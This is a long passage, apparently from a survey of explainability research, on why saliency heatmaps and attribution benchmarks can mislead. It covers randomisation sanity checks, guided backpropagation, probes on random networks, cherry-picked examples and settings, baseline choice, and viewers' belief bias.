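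Adebayo and colleagues also note that random convolutional networks can be useful. Other researchers have fitted such networks to a single picture to remove noise or fill in missing parts. A heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights may therefore still reflect the network's architecture. But the architecture is the same whether the network relies on the cat or the sofa, so such a heatmap can't show which one it uses.

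### A digit on a black background

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline. On MNIST, where the black background is coded as zero, this multiplication is enough to make the digit appear in the heatmap.

The invented numbers below describe a row of seven pixels that crosses the stroke of a digit. They include two unrelated gradients, one representing a trained network and the other a random one.

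| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, random | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Input times gradient, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient, random | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If a program displays absolute values, both products show a stroke that is brightest in the middle, and they rank the pixels in the same order (a rank correlation of exactly 1). With the signs restored, the correlation is −0.09. For the random network, the sides of the stroke are evidence against the class, and taking absolute values hides this.

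Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, found both effects in real digits. Their paper, *A Note about*, replies to an early version of the work by Adebayo and co-authors. They point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and that integrated gradients with a black baseline must assign zero to each of these pixels, whatever the network. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute values. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 when the same half of their entries is set to zero.

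They then compared the trained and randomised networks on 50 digits, leaving out the black pixels. The correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and it stayed there because both maps were still multiplied by the digit's brightness. Maps made by multiplying digits by random numbers correlated at 0.424, so the remaining similarity does not depend on the network. The signed correlation over all pixels fell to 0.

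Sundararajan and Taly conclude that the insensitivity comes from how people measured and displayed the attributions. This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients produces, because a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline, whether the network is random or trained. But most people see only the picture, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisations need more work. A clear outline of a digit is no evidence about the network, because multiplying by the input guarantees it.

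In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed the role of the multiplication by running cascading randomisation on an Inception network with and without the factor $(x - x')$ in integrated gradients. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps with the factor, which kept the picture's structure. They recommend looking at both versions to see how much of a heatmap comes from the input.

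The problem was much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, after training it further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, and people usually add up the attributions over that list to get one value per fragment. The positive and negative attributions largely cancel, and the list has no visible shape for them to copy. After randomisation, the attributions from both versions of integrated gradients had little in common with the originals.

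### Guided backpropagation as partial image recovery

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so it needs a different explanation. Nie and colleagues found one by analyzing a small network with random weights, made up of one layer of $N$ convolutional filters, a ReLU, and an output layer.

Take one small patch $y$ of a photograph. Filter $w_i$ responds to it with $w_i^\top y$, and the output weight $V_i$ determines how that response affects the class score. On the way back, the gradient adds up the filters, each multiplied by its $V_i$. The ordinary ReLU rule leaves out filters that responded negatively to the patch. Guided backpropagation also leaves out those with a negative $V_i$. If all the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, what remains is on average

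$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, V_i)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The result is a copy of the patch $y$, scaled to a standard strength. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively to $y$ all point at least slightly towards it. When the method averages them, their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel and the component along $y$ remains. The method replaces each patch of the photograph with such a copy, and together the copies approximately restore the photograph. The result doesn't depend on the class, so the map for "cat" is the same as the map for "aeroplane".

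The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative output weights, which average to zero, so the copies of the photograph cancel and leave noise. The rule that made guided backpropagation's maps much sharper therefore also makes them resemble the photograph.

The averaging works well only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, Nie and colleagues obtained a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. When they instead connected each of 4,096 hidden units to the whole photograph, they got only noise. Even with 70,000 such units and a smaller photograph, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

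Training changes the result somewhat, because many first-layer filters in a trained network respond to edges, and patches without edges are filtered out. In a version of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer network, with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. In the trained version, it kept the cat's outline and removed some of the background, so a viewer would think the network was concentrating on the cat.

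Guided backpropagation depends partly on the model's weights, but this dependence has little to do with the model's decision. Nie and colleagues found that the map stayed almost the same when the convolutional layers were trained but the layers above them were random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

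*When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds a related problem in several other methods that modify the backward pass. It treats the pass through many layers as a product of matrices. Under some of the modified rules, this product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The heatmap then has the same shape whichever class the backward pass starts from. Of the modified methods tested, only DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with differences from a baseline, avoided this problem.

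### Whether the task decides the result

A heatmap that stays similar when the network is randomised isn't always wrong. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit. A faithful map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the only object in the image, so a faithful map for it might highlight the digit too. The two maps would then be similar because of the task, not because of a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same of ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

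In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps of the trained network $M_t$ and the random network $M'$ over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M)$ is the heatmap for image $x$ and network $M$. If the difference is zero for ordinary digit recognition but not for another task that could include the same image, the method does depend on the network.

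In one such task they built, half of the MNIST digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. The trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. In another task, some images contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had to classify.

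A third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network.

These results show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on what a network has learned. They fit Nie and colleagues' finding that trained filters determine which patches survive. But the evidence consists of example pictures, and Yona and Greenfeld didn't check whether the maps change with the class. Their argument also limits what a viewer can learn from a heatmap of an ordinary photograph. If the correct map for a trained network looks like the map for a random one, a heatmap that looks right can't show that the network has learned anything, even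 if the method is faithful.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts the randomisation result among the strongest empirical criticisms of guided backpropagation, but presents it as a finding about standard image classifiers rather than a theorem.

### Noise, layer order and what a pass means

Researchers have also questioned the way the test compares heatmaps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered the regions that each method ranked highest with a blurred copy of the photograph. The network's score fell faster for guided backpropagation than for the gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients, which made guided backpropagation the more faithful method by this measure, even though it does badly in the randomisation test.

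Part of their explanation concerns SSIM. For patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is the average of a patch, $v$ its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance between the patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which is the best result in this test. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise. Their good scores could therefore reflect how noisy they are rather than how much they depend on the weights.

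The order of randomisation also matters. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no higher layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave that pixel blank both before and after the higher layers are randomised. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will also probably contribute most to the output when the higher layers have random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this in ResNet-34, where the class scores before and after randomisation were still strongly correlated. A faithful explanation should change little in such cases.

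These points weaken any ranking based on partly randomised networks, but they don't explain the X-ray example, where every layer was random. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from covering parts of the image is also limited, because it relies on artificial images. They accept that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation. They advise using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

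*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair the test. One version randomises the model's layers from the bottom up and averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This removes much of the noise that had improved the gradient methods' scores. The SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad maps rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounted for only about a tenth of it.

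Their other version does without a similarity measure. It calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the attribution values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range, and records how much it rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat e$ the one for the random network. The idea is that a random network has less orderly outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly too. Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, so the ranking again depended on how they ran the test.

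None of these versions of the randomisation test can show that a method is faithful. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and paint the output as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would give a completely different picture, so the program would pass with nearly perfect scores while explaining nothing. Passing is still necessary for faithfulness, at least when the randomisation changes how the network handles the image. Yona and Greenfeld add that the requirement may be too weak to help choose among methods, since both methods they tested pass on their tasks.

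Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight and label versions to networks that locate objects in photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses cascading randomisation to check the maps of a new image classifier. It reports low similarity after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This inference is too strong, because low similarity only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

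### Plausible explanations of random networks

Several newer kinds of explanation can also look convincing for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery gave plausible results on networks with random weights. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can hopefully name. Circuit discovery searches for a small part of a network that is responsible for a behaviour.

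The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 places where nothing is happening and accepts any result that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass.

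*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of a randomly initialised BERT on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each sentence and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the words. They reduced these averages to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and correlated every component in every layer with the sentiment labels. Several correlations were nominally significant, although the network had learned nothing about language. A linear probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it hadn't seen.

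The individual correlations in the random BERT were weak and probably would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 tests would need a p-value below 0.005%.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it need not be a fluke. Different words enter even a random network as different numbers, and some of this information remains after passing through random layers. A probe can learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative. It would then perform better than guessing, and more data would make that clearer, but this would not show that the network computes sentiment.

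To separate what the network has learned from what was already in its input, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained network with $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$, the estimated probability of such a result from a random network is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

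With 100 copies, a result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of them do as well as the trained network.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. But no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers came closer to doing so. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the representations of the individual words.

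Comparison with random layers does not rule out every effect. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe can estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. The model's word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that training had added some knowledge of geography.

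Neither correction can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny system with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the output unchanged, so the other unit alone seems to explain the system. Both of these one-unit explanations are accurate for every input. An experimenter can distinguish each from the full explanation by setting the unit it leaves out to 1 while $X$ is 0. The output becomes 1, but the one-unit explanation predicts 0.

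## Choices of examples, colours and settings made before anyone looks

Before anyone judges a heatmap, a researcher has chosen the photograph, the rival methods shown beside it, the colours and several settings. Each choice can change a viewer's opinion of an explanation method, even though the network stays the same. Few of these choices have a single correct answer, so a researcher who hopes for a good result has some freedom to choose options that produce one.

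### Picking the images

Suppose a method's heatmaps look right on 20% of images and a researcher runs it on 100 images. About 20 heatmaps will look right, more than enough to fill a four-image figure. If the researcher instead picked four images at random, all four heatmaps would look right with probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or once in 625 figures.

Readers who don't know how the researcher chose the images learn almost nothing from a figure showing four good heatmaps. If the researcher chose four images at random, a method that looked right on 80% of images would produce four good heatmaps with probability 0.41, which is 256 times the probability for a method that looked right on 20%. If the researcher hand-picked the four from 100 images, the figure wouldn't help readers tell these methods apart, because both would almost certainly supply four good heatmaps. Even a method that looked right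 on only 5% of images would do so about three times in four.

Selective examples can also make a method look better than an equally good rival. If methods A and B each look right on half of all images, independently of each other, then on about 25 images in 100 A looks right and B looks wrong, and on another 25 the reverse is true. The inventor of either method could fill a convincing figure with images on which only their own method looks right.

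Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection can lead researchers to cherry-pick examples that overemphasise some feature or property, possibly without intending to. Nobody can inspect all the models, inputs and settings that matter, so a researcher who stops after a few heatmaps that make sense has already made a selection.

They also say that visual inspection adds researcher degrees of freedom. Simmons and co-authors use this term for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to collect more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Each decision may be defensible, but researchers who make these decisions after seeing the results can drift towards the result they wanted.

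Leavitt and Morcos think the appeal of pictures makes this worse. A vivid graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. A reader who feels this has little reason to wonder about the 80 heatmaps the researcher left out.

Explanations in words can also be cherry-picked. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it as a man. The lender had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have given her the one changing only her gender. Hinns and colleagues call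 an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's real rule.

A provider can hide how it chose its explanations by announcing a different rule afterwards. In a test on census records, the provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed that it only preferred explanations with few changes. An auditor who compared the first 10 explanations with the stated rule would have found nothing wrong, while one who checked 100 would have found eight that didn't follow it.

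### One picture of one neuron

Researchers often illustrate what a single neuron in a network responds to by finding or generating the image that activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos retell Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, which looks like television static, but for which the generating method may return a plain grey square.

The geometry of high-dimensional noise explains this. Suppose each of an image's $d$ pixels varies independently around grey, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability density is highest where every pixel is exactly grey, so a neuron whose response follows the density responds most to the grey square. Yet the distance of a typical noise image from that square is

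$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \text{grey})^2} \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the distance between a noise image and the grey square is $224\,\sigma$, and it varies by less than $\sigma$ from one noise image to the next, so almost no real static comes close to the grey square. A viewer who saw only the optimal input might conclude that the neuron detects blank surfaces.

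A well-chosen neuron can also misrepresent the network around it. Radford and co-authors found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track sentiment. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off and found that the network still detected sentiment almost as well. This test is limited, because the network learned its other weights while that neuron was working. But the result shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret without being important.

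### Colours, scales and smoothing

A heatmap shows attributions as colours, and whoever makes it must first decide whether to keep their signs or use absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found that after a network is randomised, a map of absolute values can keep its outline even though the signs have changed completely.

The colour scale also affects how a map looks. Suppose nearly all attributions in a map lie between 0 and 1, but one pixel has a value of 50. If the brightest colour stands for 50, nearly everything else falls in the bottom 2% of the scale and the map looks black. To keep the rest of the map visible, Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) does the same. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the brightest colour, so viewers can't see that one of them had a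 far higher value than the others.

Normalisation, which rescales each map to a common range, can make a map of tiny attributions look as vivid as a map of large ones. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to between −1 and 1. They acknowledged that this can ignore a method's special properties, such as the meaningful total that integrated gradients attributions add up to, but argued that viewers usually can't see such properties.

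The choice of noise level in SmoothGrad is more circular, because Smilkov and colleagues made it by eye. This is a sensible way to get a readable picture, but if someone chooses a noise level because the heatmaps look right, their appearance is no longer evidence for the method.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the display alone affects people's judgement. They produced Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs and divided participants into three groups of 30. One group saw the maps as heatmaps, one as contour lines, and one as masks, which show only the regions above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of a map with different thresholds or colour ranges and selected those that captured the object well.

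When a map fitted the object badly, the type of display made little difference. As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, but the number rose about twice as steeply for contours and heatmaps as for masks (slopes of 8.5, 8.0 and 4.4). For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the heatmap's viewer overlooked the dimmer colours around the bear and accepted the dark area at its waist, whereas a mask that cut the bear in two was harder to accept.

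Participants were also more willing to accept maps that spilled over the edge of the object than maps that covered too little of it. All these judgements were about the object in the photograph, so they can't show which display gives a better idea of the network.

### Graphics that change trust in a model

Display choices also affect what people think of the model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, about a biased model that recommended whether to approve loans. On test data, it approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven scenarios with one style of explanatory graphic and answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and how far they trusted it.

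Three controlled experiments compared pairs of surveys. The table gives the effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a graphic, same model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one, same graphic | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
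| Using a busier graphic instead of a simpler one, same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the experiment on explicit values, participants saw plots of how the output would change if one feature changed. Some could also hover over a plot to read the direction and size of each feature's effect. These participants understood the model better, noticed more bias and trusted the model less, which was the right response because it was biased. Adding the values gave participants more information as well as changing how the plots looked, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style.

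A comparison of busy and simple graphics added plots of alternative outcomes to the busy version and removed the axes from the simple one. Comprehension hardly changed, but the busier graphic raised trust nearly half as much as a fairer model did. A developer who asked users which graphic made them trust the model more, and chose on that basis, would pick the one that made the model's bias harder to notice.

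These effects on questionnaire answers are small, and the model used only five features. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included features such as sex.

### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline of integrated gradients can change the attributions. A black baseline gives zero attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, just as it does to the black background of an MNIST digit. A baseline of any other single colour would do the same to pixels of that colour.

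Other baselines also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the photograph gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. A baseline of random noise can leave gaps where it happens to match the photograph. Averaging over many noise images fills the gaps, but someone still has to choose the kind of noise.

Zero can also be a poor way to represent missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would attribute none of the model's prediction of high risk to blood sugar.

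In a linear model, feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is its baseline value. Suppose a model of rainfall has a weight of 2 for sea temperature, the sea is at 26 degrees and its long-term average is 27. The contribution is 52 relative to a baseline of zero degrees and −2 relative to the average. On a map with positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue, changing the baseline from zero to the average would turn the same patch of ocean from red to blue. Both numbers are correct, but one measures the effect of the sea being warmer than zero degrees and the other the effect of it being cooler than average. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) therefore calls attribution without a stated baseline an ill-defined task, and reports that researchers applying attribution in geoscience seemed to have overlooked this.

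Stating the baseline tells readers what the heatmap compares the input with, but the baseline may still be unsuitable. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an average state of the climate system may never occur in reality. A model trained on realistic states may then respond strangely to the baseline, or to inputs between the baseline and the real input.

### Settings that decide which method wins

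Researchers often turn to numerical scores to avoid judging heatmaps by eye, but these scores have settings too. Some tests remove the highest-ranked pixels first and add up the network's output at each step. For these, the researcher has to choose how many pixels to replace at a time and what to replace them with.

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that these decisions can change which explanation method ranks best. It compares the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution by running the model on many altered inputs. On MNIST, the gradient ranked best when pixels were replaced with uniform noise, but layer-wise relevance propagation ranked best when they were blurred.

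| Method | Score with uniform noise | Score with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | **19.31** |

Lower scores are better, and other researchers commonly use both replacements. Wickstrøm and colleagues then let an optimiser choose among 18 combinations of commonly used settings (three replacements, three step sizes, and whether to normalise the attributions). On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. On ImageNet, the gradient came first every time, although its lead over KernelSHAP could shrink from 3% to 0.6%.

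As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. The gradient method had scored best on three of the four datasets under their initial settings, which they had based on the literature. But it came last in the overall average, with 0.41 against 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.29 for layer-wise relevance propagation (lower is better). This order is not very reliable either, because the ranks varied so much between settings.

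Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, later found the same instability with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They also proved that it occurs in a linear model with score $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the score, so input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion give the best order of removal. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's brightness, so the gradient and SmoothGrad do best. Whether methods that measure attribution or sensitivity do best therefore depends on the replacement.

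The choice of settings can also put a competing method at a disadvantage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares a new variant of integrated gradients with the original on 500 ImageNet images, using a score where higher is better. The new method scores 0.345 and the original 0.156 with the default black baseline, but the scores are 0.314 and 0.304 with a blurred baseline. The paper reports both results, but the default alone would have made a small improvement look very large.

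Some other recent papers also report more than one setting. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates methods with two kinds of replacement and measures how much the choice changes the scores. Averaging makes the results harder to manipulate, but an average alone can hide changes in the methods' ranking between settings.

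### What it would cost to choose in advance

Examples chosen for their clarity are useful for teaching how a method works, but they shouldn't be used as evidence of how often it works. Every paper has to choose some examples because a printed page has room for only a few heatmaps, and readers learn more from clear cases than from blurry photographs of ambiguous objects.

Random selection can also miss rare cases that matter. Lapuschkin and co-authors found copyright tags in only about a fifth of the horse photographs, so four drawn at random would have included no tag 41% of the time. A paper can avoid this by printing the unusual cases, with their frequency, alongside a random sample. Space is not much of an obstacle because examples can go online. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and posted more than 200 examples.

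Fixing the settings in advance has different drawbacks. A rule that suits one dataset can fail on another. For example, replacing pixels with zero may be acceptable for natural photographs, but it doesn't change the black background of an MNIST digit. Researchers also can't correct a poor setting after seeing the results, though they could tune it on separate images first. Testing every reasonable setting avoids the choice but takes more computation, 18 times as much in the study by Wickstrøm and colleagues. They used only 100 ImageNet images because the larger images required so much computation.

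Readers can't easily check afterwards whether a researcher kept to such a plan. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs of a program that generates counterfactual explanations partly at random. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other avoided sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better by that measure. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures and constraints over attempts to detect cherry-picking later. If a researcher publishes the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, an auditor can reproduce the examples but can't tell how many other seeds the researcher tried.

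## How viewers' prior beliefs change their verdicts

Even when a researcher draws the examples at random and fixes every setting in advance, the people who judge the explanations already have beliefs about cats, birds or loan applicants. Psychologists have studied for decades how such beliefs interfere with reasoning. Experiments with explanation methods have since shown that these beliefs can change which of two methods ranks higher.

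### Confirmation bias and belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with the syllogism "All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore, no birds can fly." The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. It remains valid if "cats" replaces "birds", but people more often call the bird version invalid. Both versions contain the false premise that no animals can fly, so the difference must come from the conclusion, which people know is false for birds but find believable for cats.

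The bias also works in the other direction. All flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. Many people accept this argument because its conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would prove that cats are dogs because both have tails. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss the example about roses and report how often participants in a classic experiment by Evans and co-authors called an argument valid:

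| Conclusion | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, a believable conclusion made people more willing to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. This goes against what the figures above suggest, that people stop distinguishing good arguments from bad ones when they like the conclusion. The effect of believability varied with people's reasoning ability.

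Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept what agrees with an existing belief. It affects both which evidence people look for and how they weigh it. People tend to seek cases that confirm a hypothesis rather than cases that could refute it. Belief bias can appear when people can see all the evidence and, as Trippas and colleagues point out, even when the belief matters little to them, such as the belief that roses are flowers.

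Suppose a heatmap for the photograph of a cat on a sofa highlights the ears and part of the sofa. A viewer with confirmation bias would notice the ears, overlook the sofa, and perhaps look for more photographs with highlighted ears. A viewer with belief bias might notice both but accept that the network used the ears because this is believable, without asking whether the method could have established it. The same viewer would demand better evidence before accepting that the network used the sofa. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that confirmation bias is a particular risk for developers evaluating their own systems.

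Belief is harder to overcome when judging a heatmap than when judging a syllogism. A careful reader can work out whether a syllogism's conclusion follows because the premises are on the page. A heatmap doesn't show the network's computation, so even a careful viewer has little except belief to check it against. González and colleagues note that people rely more on their beliefs when they are short of time, and that crowd workers have a financial reason to hurry. More time could help them with a task that contains the information needed to solve it, but not with a heatmap alone.

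### Predicting the answers of a strong model and an odd one

González and colleagues gave participants a task with a right answer, known as forward prediction. A reading-comprehension model receives a question and a Wikipedia passage, and selects words from the passage as its answer. Participants had to predict which words the model would select, whether or not those words were correct. When a model is usually right, participants can do well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation.

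To separate the two, González and colleagues used two BERT-based models, one strong and one deliberately odd. They trained the strong model on SQuAD 2.0, a standard collection of such questions. They trained the odd one to select the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs. For example, when asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the odd model selects "recorded".

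Psychologists measure belief bias with a similar contrast. According to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, they count a response as biased if a person misjudges a syllogism whose validity conflicts with its believability but correctly judges the matching syllogism in which the two agree.

The 123 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw the ten words with the highest attributions according to the gradient, another saw the ten highest according to integrated gradients, and a third saw no explanation. After each prediction, participants saw the model's actual answer and could learn from it. Each participant answered 35 questions, and González and colleagues discarded the first 15 as practice. Some passages contained an added sentence of a kind that misleads models but not people.

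The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer. The numbers in brackets show how often they gave the true answer to the question.

| Model and passage | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, original | 0.45 (0.46) | **0.84** (0.88) | 0.79 (0.81) |
| Strong, misleading sentence | 0.38 (0.48) | **0.52** (0.35) | 0.49 (0.60) |
| Odd, original | 0.16 (0.48) | 0.58 (0.22) | **0.69** (0.06) |
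| Odd, misleading sentence | 0.12 (0.34) | 0.63 (0.18) | **0.72** (0.15) |

On the original passages, participants without explanations gave the true answer three times as often as the odd model's answer. They had seen a series of the odd model's answers, and its rule can be stated in one sentence, but they didn't learn it.

With the strong model and original passages, integrated gradients scored 0.84 and the gradient scored 0.79. This was the usual test setup, and a researcher who stopped there could have recommended integrated gradients, which also has theoretical advantages. With the odd model, where participants' beliefs about the right answer did not help them, the gradient scored 0.69 and integrated gradients scored 0.58, a difference that González and colleagues report as statistically significant.

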